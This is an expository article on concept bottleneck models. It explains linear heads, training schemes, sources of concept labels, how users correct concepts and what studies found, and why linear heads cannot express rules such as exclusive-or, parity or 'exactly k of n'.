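# Concept bottleneck models and the limits of linear heads

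## How a concept bottleneck model classifies

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. First it estimates which properties an input has, from a fixed list of properties that people can name and recognise. Then it computes the class from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the list might include "wing is spotted", and the class is a species. For an X-ray of a knee, it might include "bone spur present", and the class is a grade of arthritis. The named properties are the model's *concepts*, and the row of numbers holding their estimates is the *concept layer*. This layer is the bottleneck because all the information the second step receives passes through it.

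Most image classifiers have no such layer. An ordinary neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the class. An engineer can print them out, but none of them is assigned to a named concept such as bone spurs.

Classifying through named properties is an older idea than today's networks. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces from attributes that people had picked, and Lampert and colleagues did the same for animals. End-to-end networks later became more accurate than such systems. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the approach for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which gave the design its present name.

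### The detector and the head

The model's prediction for an input x is f(g(x)). The *concept detector* g turns x into k scores, one for each concept, and the *head* f turns those scores into a class. (Some papers swap the letters f and g.) The detector is usually a large network whose workings nobody can follow in detail, while the head is small. Koh and colleagues show how to build both from an existing network by resizing one of its layers to k units and training each unit to match one concept.

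The usual choice for f is a *linear head*. It gives every class y a score, which is a weighted sum of the concept scores c₁ to cₖ plus a constant:

s(y) = w(y,1)·c₁ + w(y,2)·c₂ + … + w(y,k)·cₖ + b(y)

The model picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, subtracting the second class's score from the first's gives a single weighted sum, and the model picks the first class when that sum is above zero.

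Take an invented example with the classes "severe arthritis" and "not severe". Suppose the detector returns 0.9 for "bone spur present", 0.2 for "joint space of normal width" and 0.7 for "bone hardened under the cartilage". Let the weights be 2, −1 and 1, and the constant −1.5. The sum is

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.8

which is above zero, so the model predicts severe arthritis. To express the sum as a probability, the model passes it through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−0.8), and gets about 0.69.

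This prediction can be broken down by concept. The bone spur added 1.8, the hardened bone added 0.7, and the faint sign of a normal joint space subtracted 0.2. Recent models still give users this kind of breakdown. For example, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) splits each class score into a constant for the class and a positive or negative contribution from every concept. The weights are the same for every image, so raising the bone-spur score by 0.1 in the example adds 0.2 to the sum, whatever else the X-ray shows. These fixed weights make the head easy to interpret, but they also restrict the rules it can follow.

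### Hard and soft concepts

The scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 are probabilities. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) defines concepts as *soft* when the head receives such probabilities unchanged, and as *hard* when it receives only zeros and ones.

The choice changes the answer even when the weights stay the same. Rounding the three scores gives 1, 0 and 1, which raises the sum to 1.5 and the probability of severe arthritis to 0.82. Park's hard model applies the head to every possible row of zeros and ones instead of rounding, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability the detector gives its row. With three concepts there are eight rows, and if the concepts are independent given the image, the average in the example is about 0.67.

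A soft score holds more information than a hard one, since 0.51 and 0.99 both round to 1. In Park's experiments, the extra information made little difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the soft model classified 39.3% correctly and the hard model 38.0%. On the ten-category version, CIFAR-10, the soft model classified 69.6% correctly and the hard model 68.8%. On bird photographs and synthetic data, the two models differed by no more than the variation between training runs. A drawback of soft scores is that they can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the named concept.

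A third option is to give the head the *logits*, the raw real-valued scores from which the detector computes the probabilities. Logits also count as soft concepts. Koh and colleagues used them in most of their bird models, and when they switched one model to probabilities, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

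### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its true class y. Training uses two measures of error, or *losses*. The concept loss L_C measures how far a predicted concept is from its true value, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the predicted class is from the true class. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training a model with these losses.

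*Independent* training fits the detector by minimising the concept loss, and separately fits the head by minimising L_Y(f(c), y), where c contains the true concept values. After training, the head instead receives the detector's predicted concepts, which contain errors that were absent from the head's training data.

*Sequential* training removes this mismatch by training the detector first, as before, and then training the head on the detector's output to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). If the detector is poor at judging bill shape, for instance, the head can learn to give that concept less weight.

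In *joint* training both parts learn at once, by minimising the sum over all examples of

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [L_C(g₁(x), c₁) + … + L_C(gₖ(x), cₖ)]

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class. As λ shrinks to zero, the concept labels lose all influence and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with an unusually sized layer. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. In between, the detector may let a concept's prediction deviate from its label if that helps to get the class right. The formula has hardly changed since 2020. The version in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and divides the concept part by k so that a longer list of concepts does not automatically weigh more.

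### The first results, on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tried all three schemes on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-ray records from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with the disease or at risk of it. The model had to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, which radiologists use to assign the grade. The second task used the CUB dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

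The bird models used a linear head, while the knee models used a multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network. The paper's appendix describes three layers, the first two with 50 units each.

| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
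| End-to-end, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models are comparable to end-to-end ones. That is fair for knees, and even understates the results. For birds, it overstates the results of two of the three training schemes, whose error rates were over six percentage points higher than the end-to-end network's. The third scheme, joint training, closed most of that gap. The network in the last row of the table learned to predict the concepts but did not have to classify through them, and it beat the plain end-to-end network on both tasks. Some of the bottleneck's success on knees may therefore come from the extra labels rather than the design.

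The linear head is unlikely to be the cause of the worse result on birds, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values. The head therefore has at most 200 correct rows of zeros and ones to tell apart, which a linear head can always do if no two species share a row. For each species, it can use a weight of 1 for every concept the species has and −1 for every concept it lacks, then subtract the number of concepts the species has. The species' score is then zero for its own row and negative for any other, so the right species always scores highest when the concepts are correct. We can therefore learn little from the bird task about what a linear head can do when the rule is harder.

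### Where the concepts come from

People supplied the concept labels for both tasks, and the labels were noisy. Radiologists graded the knee X-rays for 18 features besides the overall grade, usually with one reader per feature. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these features because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. The bird labels came from crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds, one worker per label, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then kept the 112 of 312 attributes that at least ten species shared.

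Labels of this kind are expensive, and nobody has collected them for most tasks, so much of the later work tries to do without them. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) split the job between two existing models. To get the concept names, they prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted names longer than 30 characters, names too similar to a class or to one another, and names that matched few of the training images. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, this left 4,505 concepts. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses two of the same three questions, now with GPT-4.

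To build a detector from the list of concept names, Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, where an image and a fitting caption lie close together. The dot product of an image's vector and a concept name's vector gives a similarity score, and they train the detector on these scores instead of human labels. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) uses the CLIP similarities directly as the concept scores, so g needs no training. Its concepts are descriptive phrases from GPT-3, such as "brown head with white stripes" for a sparrow.

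Oikarinen and colleagues' detector is linear. It multiplies the image's feature vector by one matrix, and the head multiplies the result by another. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so an ordinary linear classifier without any concepts could produce the same class scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes this point against many recent models and argues that they bypass their concepts altogether. The algebra is certain, but it doesn't prove that conclusion, because the first matrix is fitted to concept scores and not class labels. Only experiments can settle whether the concept names matter to the prediction.

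In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine-made labels with human ones. They measured precision, the share of a model's labels that the human labels confirm, and recall, the share of the human labels that the model recovers. On the bird photographs, Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, while CLIP had only 0.53 and 0.58. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple coloured objects, CLIP was the best of the three models they tried, with 0.32 and 0.30. CLIP's training data very probably included colours and shapes, and Debole and colleagues think the artificial look of the images caused the low scores.

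In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues propose a compromise in which people label a small part of the data and a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends their labels to the remaining images, based on how close the images are in CLIP's space. With human labels for as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than those of models that relied on machine labels alone.

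Another approach is to find the concepts first and name them later. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. This network re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a vector in CLIP's space, so they named it after the nearest of the 20,000 most frequent English words. The names included "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", and the "asleep" item picked out sleeping animals of different species. The method avoids choosing concepts that CLIP cannot detect. Not every name fits well, though. In a user study, the further an item lay from its nearest word, the less people could see what its images had in common.

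### How common linear heads are

The head tends to be linear, whatever the source of the concepts. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed the literature and classified 108 works by their components. A count of their table gives 70 works (65%) with only a linear head, 16 with only a multilayer perceptron, and one with both. Six use symbolic rules, three use graph neural networks, three use language models, and the remaining nine fit none of these groups. These counts are approximate because the table has one entry per work. For example, it lists Koh and colleagues under "linear", although their knee model, unlike their bird model, does not have a linear head. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) finds that most work on interpretability, not just on concept bottleneck models, also puts simple linear models on top of the concepts.

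Concept bottleneck models usually use a linear head mainly because it is easy to interpret. Knab and colleagues say that users should be able to understand how the concepts led to the decision as well as which concepts the model found, and a perceptron may gain accuracy but make the decision harder to understand. The weights of a linear head provide that explanation directly. Debole and colleagues describe the usual head as a *sparse* linear layer, in which most weights are zero. This leaves fewer weights to read. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 weights per class, but Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the training so that only 25 to 35 of them are nonzero.

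Knab and colleagues add that early work found linear heads accurate enough, given high-quality concepts. But even fully correct concepts can be the wrong kind for a weighted sum. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, imagine a toy dataset that makes this easy to examine. Each image contains between one and four shapes, and each shape is a square or a circle, colored orange or blue. If position does not matter, only 69 different collections of shapes are possible. Turan and colleagues also assume a perfect detector, so any mistake must come from the head.

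The detector's output for such an image has four *slots*, one per possible object. Each slot records whether an object is there and, if so, its shape and colour. Suppose an image shows an orange square, a blue circle and a blue square. Three slots are then occupied, and the "blue" entry is 1 in two of them. A linear head can pick out the images with at least two blue shapes. It gives each of the four "blue" entries a weight of 1, every other entry a weight of 0, and sets the constant to −1.5. The image above scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Images with three or four blue shapes score higher, and those with one or none score below zero.

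## What the concept layer lets a person read and correct

A concept layer lets people read what the model detected and correct it. Anyone who doubts this count of blue shapes can compare the four "blue" entries with the picture, change any that are wrong, and recompute the class. The layer also helps people find out whether a wrong class came from a detector that detected a concept incorrectly or a head that combined correct concepts badly.

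### Reading the scores and locating an error

Reading the concepts is only useful if the scores are accurate. The detectors in Koh and colleagues' bird models got between 3.1% and 3.4% of concepts wrong. Koh and colleagues also trained a *linear probe* for each concept on an ordinary network with no concept layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that predicts whether the concept is present. The probes got 9.3% wrong. People who know in advance which concepts they want to read are therefore better off training a model on those concepts than searching for them afterwards.

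A model can classify well even when it detects some of its concepts poorly. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained a model with a linear head to separate fraudulent emails from legitimate ones using six concepts. It classified 92.3% of the test emails correctly, but it detected "attachment interaction", meaning that the email encourages the reader to open a file, in only 7% of the emails labeled with that concept. *ReCAP* (2026) raises the same concern in medicine, where a correct diagnosis can rest on wrongly predicted findings.

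The display can also omit information that the head uses. Bogani and colleagues showed each concept as a box, blue if detected and grey if not, but the head used scores between −1 and 1. Two emails with the same blue boxes could therefore be classified differently, and the instructions warned participants about this.

To locate an error, a person can run the head on the true concept values and compare the result with its output on the predicted ones. If f(c) is right where f(g(x)) was wrong, the detector caused the mistake. If f(c) is also wrong, the cause is either the head or a list of concepts that lacks something the task needs. Bogani and colleagues ran their email head on the dataset's own concept labels, and its accuracy was 93%, less than one point above the full model's. Better detection would therefore improve this model's overall accuracy very little. Training a more flexible head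 on the same labels could show whether the head or the six concepts are at fault.

### Correcting a concept

Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the class is called an *intervention*. In the arthritis example, the sum was 0.8 and the model predicted severe arthritis. Suppose a radiologist sees that the apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score from 0.9 to 0. The spur no longer adds 1.8, so the sum falls to −1.0. The probability of severe arthritis falls from 0.69 to 0.27, and the model now predicts "not severe".

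Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, give the general formula for a linear head. Correcting a concept changes a class score by

(true value − predicted value) × weight

which here is (0 − 0.9) × 2 = −1.8. The other concepts do not appear in the formula, so the radiologist can work out the effect before making the change. The effects of several corrections add up, in any order.

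The same calculation explains the original prediction, because the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the detected spur. This explains how the model reached its prediction, not how arthritis develops in knees. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a predicted value, and that a concept can help predict a disease without causing it.

An accurate correction can make the prediction worse. Suppose another knee has a bone spur, a joint space of normal width and no hardened bone. The true values give a sum of 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the right answer is "not severe". The detector returns 0.6 for the spur, 0.2 for the normal joint space and 0 for the hardened bone. Its two errors cancel out, so the sum is still −0.5. If the radiologist corrects only the spur, the sum rises to 0.3 and the model wrongly predicts severe arthritis. Correcting the joint space as well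 restores the right answer. Lai and colleagues cite work by Verghese and colleagues from October 2026 showing that such partial corrections can be worse than none.

One response is to train models so that corrections rarely do damage, but a model can achieve this simply by responding less to all corrections. Lai and colleagues compared two training methods on three sets of breast ultrasound images, using models that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. One method minimised the average loss over the possible sets of corrections, and the other the worst loss. They then tested how the two models responded to corrections from the same starting prediction. When they trained and tested on the same set of images, the worst-case method reduced the harm from corrections, but it reduced their benefit by about twice as much.

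To correct a concept, the person also has to be able to see its true value. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concept labels. For the same disease, annotators had marked erythema, or reddening, less often on dark skin, where the contrast is weaker. A concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images. A clinician looking at the same image may also miss the reddening, and so have no reason to correct the model.

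### What corrections did for knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated user corrections with a program that replaced a concept's predicted value with the true value from the dataset and recomputed the answer. For the knee X-rays, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

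The effect of correcting concepts depended on the training scheme. Independent training gave slightly less accurate grades than the other two schemes when no concepts were corrected, but the most accurate grades when all ten were. The independent model's head had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply, while the other two heads had learned from predicted values. In one joint model, Koh and colleagues lowered λ, the weight on the concept loss, from 1 to 0.01. The model's concept scores then no longer matched the concepts they were named for well, and correcting them slightly increased the error.

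Koh and colleagues also replaced the knee model's perceptron with a linear head. The two heads were about equally accurate before any corrections, but corrections helped the linear one less. This surprised them, and they left it unexplained. A likely reason is that the arthritis grade is not a weighted sum of the ten findings. The concept detector's mistakes can hide this difference between the heads. Once every concept is correct, the remaining error must come from the head or from information that the concepts lack. Both heads receive the same concepts, so the gap between them must come from the heads. The gap also appeared under independent training, where a mismatch between predicted and true concept values cannot explain it.

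Corrections were more awkward for the birds, because the heads of the sequential and joint models received logits, and a logit has no natural value for "present". The program therefore used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for a present concept and the 5th for an absent one. It corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and skipped parts that were not visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups, which it chose in random order. The independently trained model again responded best to corrections. The joint model that used probabilities started out less accurate than the one that used logits, but gained more from corrections.

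These bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They rest on the assumption that users never misjudge a concept. The "true" concept values are also the majority values for the species, so each correction gives the head information about the species that a person looking at the photograph might not have.

In more recent medical simulations, the gains also varied widely. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Correcting every wrong concept raised AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 concepts raised accuracy by 8.8 points to 82.8%, while inserting wrong values made the diagnoses worse.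 *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* notes that the main weakness of its test is that the program knew in advance which concepts were wrong, whereas a radiologist would have to find them.

### Letting one correction change the other concepts

In a standard model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. The detector computes each concept's score from the image alone, and the user overwrites one score before it reaches the head. The model treats the concepts as independent given the image. It calculates the probability of a full set of concept values by multiplying their separate probabilities, so learning one concept's value doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

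Concepts often occur together. Park gives the example of birds with a black crown, which usually also have a black throat and black underparts. If the detector misses all three, the user of a standard model has to correct each one separately.

Park's latent class concept bottleneck model, from November 2026, makes use of these connections. It contains a number of *concept profiles*, each a typical combination of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". The model computes two things from an image:

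- a weight for each profile, which is the probability that the image belongs to it
- the probability of each concept within each profile, based on the evidence in the image and an adjustment specific to the profile

Concepts are independent within a profile but dependent across profiles, because seeing one concept makes some profiles more likely than others. The model learns the profiles without labels, from the concepts that occur together in the training data. One profile it learned for the bird photographs covers all-black birds from three families, including blackbirds, a crow and a cowbird.

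The arthritis example can show how a correction spreads. Suppose there are two profiles, a worn joint with weight 0.9 and a healthy joint with weight 0.1, and that the concepts have these probabilities:

| Concept | Worn joint | Healthy joint | Overall, before correction | Overall, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur present | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Joint space of normal width | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
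| Bone hardened under the cartilage | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The overall probabilities before the correction are the same 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 as before. Now the radiologist reports that there is no spur. The model updates the profile weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of that answer under the profile:

- worn joint: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- healthy joint: 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082

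Dividing both by their total of 0.1 gives new weights of 0.18 and 0.82. The probabilities within each profile stay the same, but the healthy profile now has much more weight. The probability of a normal joint space therefore rises to 0.18 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.92 = 0.78, and the probability of hardened bone falls to 0.34.

The head is still linear, and the model averages its predictions over rows of zeros and ones, as Park's hard model does. The average sum is now 0 − 0.78 + 0.34 − 1.5 = −1.94, compared with −1.0 when only the spur changed. A correction therefore has a larger effect, but one that is harder to predict. The radiologist can still see what each concept contributes, but can no longer tell the full effect of correcting the bone spur from its weight alone.

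Park also added a loss term that trains the head on true concept values, because the head receives those values once a user has corrected every concept. This gives the model some of the advantage that independent training had in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

The latent class model classified 72.4% of the bird photographs correctly before any corrections, against 67.5% for a soft concept bottleneck model. The gain was 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and only 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Park then simulated a user who always corrects the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. After five corrections, the latent class model's accuracy on the birds was 96.9%. A standard hard model reached 76.8%, and a stochastic concept bottleneck model, an earlier design that represents the connections between concepts by a Gaussian distribution over their logits, reached 87.5%.

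The bird data favor this method. They contain at most 200 different rows of labels, one per species, and Park tried models with up to 200 profiles, so a few true values can almost identify the species. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because CLIP labeled its images one by one. Accuracy there, averaged over all stages of correction, was 51.0% for the latent class model and 45.2% for the hard model. When Park reduced the latent class model to a single profile, which makes the concepts independent again, its average fell to 44.8%, so the profiles seem to be responsible for the gain.

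A user's wrong answer can spread in the same way as a right one. When Park's simulated user answered 20% of the questions wrongly, the latent class model's average accuracy on birds fell to 82.3%, slightly below the hard model's 83.0%. A second version accounts for the error rate in its Bayesian update, so an answer that conflicts with the others has little effect. It reached 93.7%, while no other model exceeded 84.0%. However, the simulation supplied the correct error rate, which would have to be estimated for real users.

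### When people make the corrections

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest study with real users. In one part, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Both models had six concepts and a linear head. The researchers divided the participants into four groups that differed in the help they received.

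| Help from the model | Emails, share correct | Sparrows, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than alone, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Showing the concepts helped with emails the model got wrong, where 68% of answers were correct, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the class.

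People mostly made corrections where they were needed. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones in the sparrow task, and 22% and 9% in the email task. Corrections were associated with better answers only in the sparrow task, where people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. The email concepts were less clear-cut. When two of the researchers labeled the test items themselves, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. The email head was also barely more accurate with the dataset's concept labels than with detected ones, so corrections could improve its accuracy only slightly.

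About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, and its advantage over people who saw only the class becomes statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.049). But this removes passive participants from only one group, so the comparison may partly measure motivation. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. That weakens the objection, but motivation could matter more when the birds are unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to check.

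The people who changed concepts also rated the model lower than the class-only group did on one of eight trust questions, whether it could outperform a novice. This may be reasonable, since they had seen more of its mistakes. An exploratory analysis of the sparrow task suggests that detection errors can also lead people to reject correct predictions. People who could see the concepts but not change them tended to do this more often as the number of wrong concepts grew, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the groups was significant, but the trend within the first group was not.

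In an earlier and much smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to tell melanomas from harmless growths in ten photographs each. The model used 22 concepts and a nonlinear head, and users could adjust each concept with a slider. The seven clinicians who adjusted concepts were 78.6% accurate, against 78.0% for the other five, a difference well within chance. Only 14 of their 93 adjustments changed the predicted class.

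The clinicians agreed with the model's first prediction on 66% of the images where they adjusted a concept and on 82% of the others. Because 66% is closer to the model's accuracy of about 70%, Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions help people trust a model to the right degree. But the clinicians chose where to intervene, and they may have chosen images where they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with a model as often as it is right also doesn't help if people agree with it on the images it gets wrong.

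In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw the concepts, such as the total of their cards, made better moves than those who saw only the recommended move. Adjusting the concepts raised people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their play. In both experiments, the adjustments usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models give weight to different concepts. Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups, 13 people each in the Blackjack experiment, and the sliders, which let users set a yes-or-no concept to a value in between. They also note that no group of clinicians saw the prediction without concepts, so the study cannot show what the concepts added.

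Other clinical evidence concerns concept explanations more broadly. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of them. In the largest, with 46 participants at six hospitals, users found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In another, seven radiologists used interactive concept explanations for prostate scans, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), a medical student and a non-expert guided a model on chest X-rays for tuberculosis by pointing out image regions instead of changing concept values. Both improved the model's results, the student more than the non-expert.

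The best-supported benefit is that people classify better with a concept bottleneck model than alone. The evidence that corrections add something beyond the predicted class comes from one task with two sparrow species and six easily visible concepts, and only from participants who chose to make corrections. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues compared different heads on the same task, so their results cannot show whether a linear head makes corrections more useful to people. Bogani and colleagues' design has also not been tested on tasks with many classes, which usually need more concepts than a user can easily check. Park's experiments had no human participants, so it is unknown whether people would welcome or even understand a correction that also changes concepts they did not edit.

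## Exclusive-or and counting: which rules a linear head can express

A concept bottleneck model with a linear head can detect every concept correctly and still predict the wrong class if the class depends on the concepts in a way that no choice of weights can reproduce. More training data won't help, and neither will user corrections, because the head already receives the right concept values. Mathematicians worked out much of the theory of such rules in the 1960s while studying earlier machines that also classified by weighted sums.

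To look at the head alone, assume the concepts are hard and always correct. Each case is then a row of zeros and ones with a class label.

### Linear separability and the midpoint test

A two-class rule labels each case positive or negative. It is *linearly separable* if some choice of weights and constant gives every positive case a score above zero and every negative case a score of zero or below. *Linear Models for Classification*, a chapter of Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), describes the same property geometrically. With two concepts, the four possible rows are the corners of a square, and the head's boundary between the classes is a straight line. With three concepts, the rows are the corners of a cube and the boundary is a plane.

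One set of weights that works is enough to show that a rule is linearly separable. Showing that a rule is not separable is harder, because it requires ruling out infinitely many possible weights. Comparing averages can rule them all out at once. If some set of positive cases has the same average as some set of negative cases on every concept, the rule is not linearly separable.

A linear head's score for the average of several cases is the average of their scores. If every positive case scores above zero, so does their average, and if every negative case scores zero or below, so does theirs. When the two averages are the same row of numbers, no weights can meet both requirements, because that row has only one score. Two cases of each kind are often enough to show this, and their average is then the midpoint between them, so "midpoint test" is a convenient name.

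The test catches every rule that is not linearly separable, as long as the lists of cases can be of any length. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) calls a rule *summable* if some list of positive cases, possibly with repeats, has the same sum, number by number, as an equally long list of negative cases. By a theorem of Elgot's, a yes-or-no rule is linearly separable exactly when it is not summable. Geometrically, two such lists have the same average, and that average is a point shared by the solid with the positive cases as corners and the solid with the negative cases as corners. If no such lists exist, the two solids do not touch, and a flat plane fits between them.

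Mathematicians still use the test. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) examines a construction that Lozin and colleagues proposed for building new separable rules from old ones. Two positive cases with the same sum as two negative cases are enough to show that the construction fails in all but one of the settings considered.

### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two concepts is true when exactly one of them is present. A linear head for it would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b that meet four conditions:

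| First concept | Second concept | Exactly one present? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no such weights exist.

The midpoint test gives the same answer in one step, because the positive cases (1,0) and (0,1) have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), as the negative cases (0,0) and (1,1).

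For an exclusive-or, the first concept has to count in favour of the class when the second is absent and against it when the second is present. A linear head cannot do this because each concept has the same effect on a weighted sum whatever else the image shows. That fixed effect also makes the head readable. Soft scores can avoid the contradiction in the proof only if their deviations from 0 and 1 carry extra information about the class.

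*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) proves the same result for the opposite rule, "both or neither". Its first proof uses the four inequalities, and its second uses symmetry. The rule treats its two inputs alike, so if some pair of weights worked, the swapped pair would work too, and so would the average of the two pairs. The two averaged weights are equal, so the score depends only on how many inputs are present. The score would have to be positive with no inputs present, not positive with one, and positive again with two. This is impossible because each added input changes the score by the same amount, so the score cannot fall and then rise.

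With two concepts, exclusive-or and its opposite are the only rules a linear head cannot express. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four rows, and the other 14 are linearly separable. The separable share falls quickly as concepts are added, to 104 of 256 rules with three concepts, 1,882 of 65,536 with four, and 94,572 of about 4.3 billion with five. These figures make linear heads look worse than they are, since nearly all of those billions of rules are arbitrary lists that nobody would use to define a class. The usefulness of a linear head depends on whether the rules people do use are separable.

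### At least, exactly and odd

Many common rules are. Let N be the number of concepts present out of n. A head that gives each concept a weight of 1 computes N plus a constant, and the constant sets the cutoff:

| Rule | Score, positive when the rule holds |
|---|---|
| All n present ("and") | N − n + 0.5 |
| At least one present ("or") | N − 0.5 |
| At least k present | N − k + 0.5 |
| At most k present | k + 0.5 − N |
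| Exactly k present, with k between 1 and n − 1 | none exists |
| An odd number present, with n at least 2 | none exists |

A linear head can also express rules that require a concept to be absent. For example, the rule "the first concept but not the second" has the score c₁ − c₂ − 0.5, which is positive only for the row (1,0).

A linear head cannot express "exactly one of n" because the rule contains an exclusive-or. If all concepts but two are absent, the rule holds when exactly one of the remaining two is present. A head that followed the full rule would also follow it in these cases, and no linear head can. The same argument applies to "exactly k of n" for every k from 1 to n − 1. If k − 1 concepts are present and n − k − 1 are absent, the rule again depends on whether exactly one of the last two is present. When k is n, the rule is a plain "and", and when k is 0, it is "none present".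 A linear head can express both.

The rule "an odd number of concepts are present", known as *parity*, also contains an exclusive-or. If all concepts outside a given pair are absent, the rule is true when exactly one of the pair is present and false otherwise.

Minsky and Papert extended their symmetry argument to any number of inputs. If a rule depends only on N, the number of inputs present, averaging the weights over all orderings of the inputs makes them equal. The score is then a multiple of N plus a constant, so it crosses zero at most once. Among these rules, a weighted sum can therefore express only single cutoffs, "more than m" or "fewer than m", and rules that give every case the same answer. "Between two and four symptoms" needs two cutoffs if fewer than two and more than four are both possible, so a weighted sum cannot express it then.

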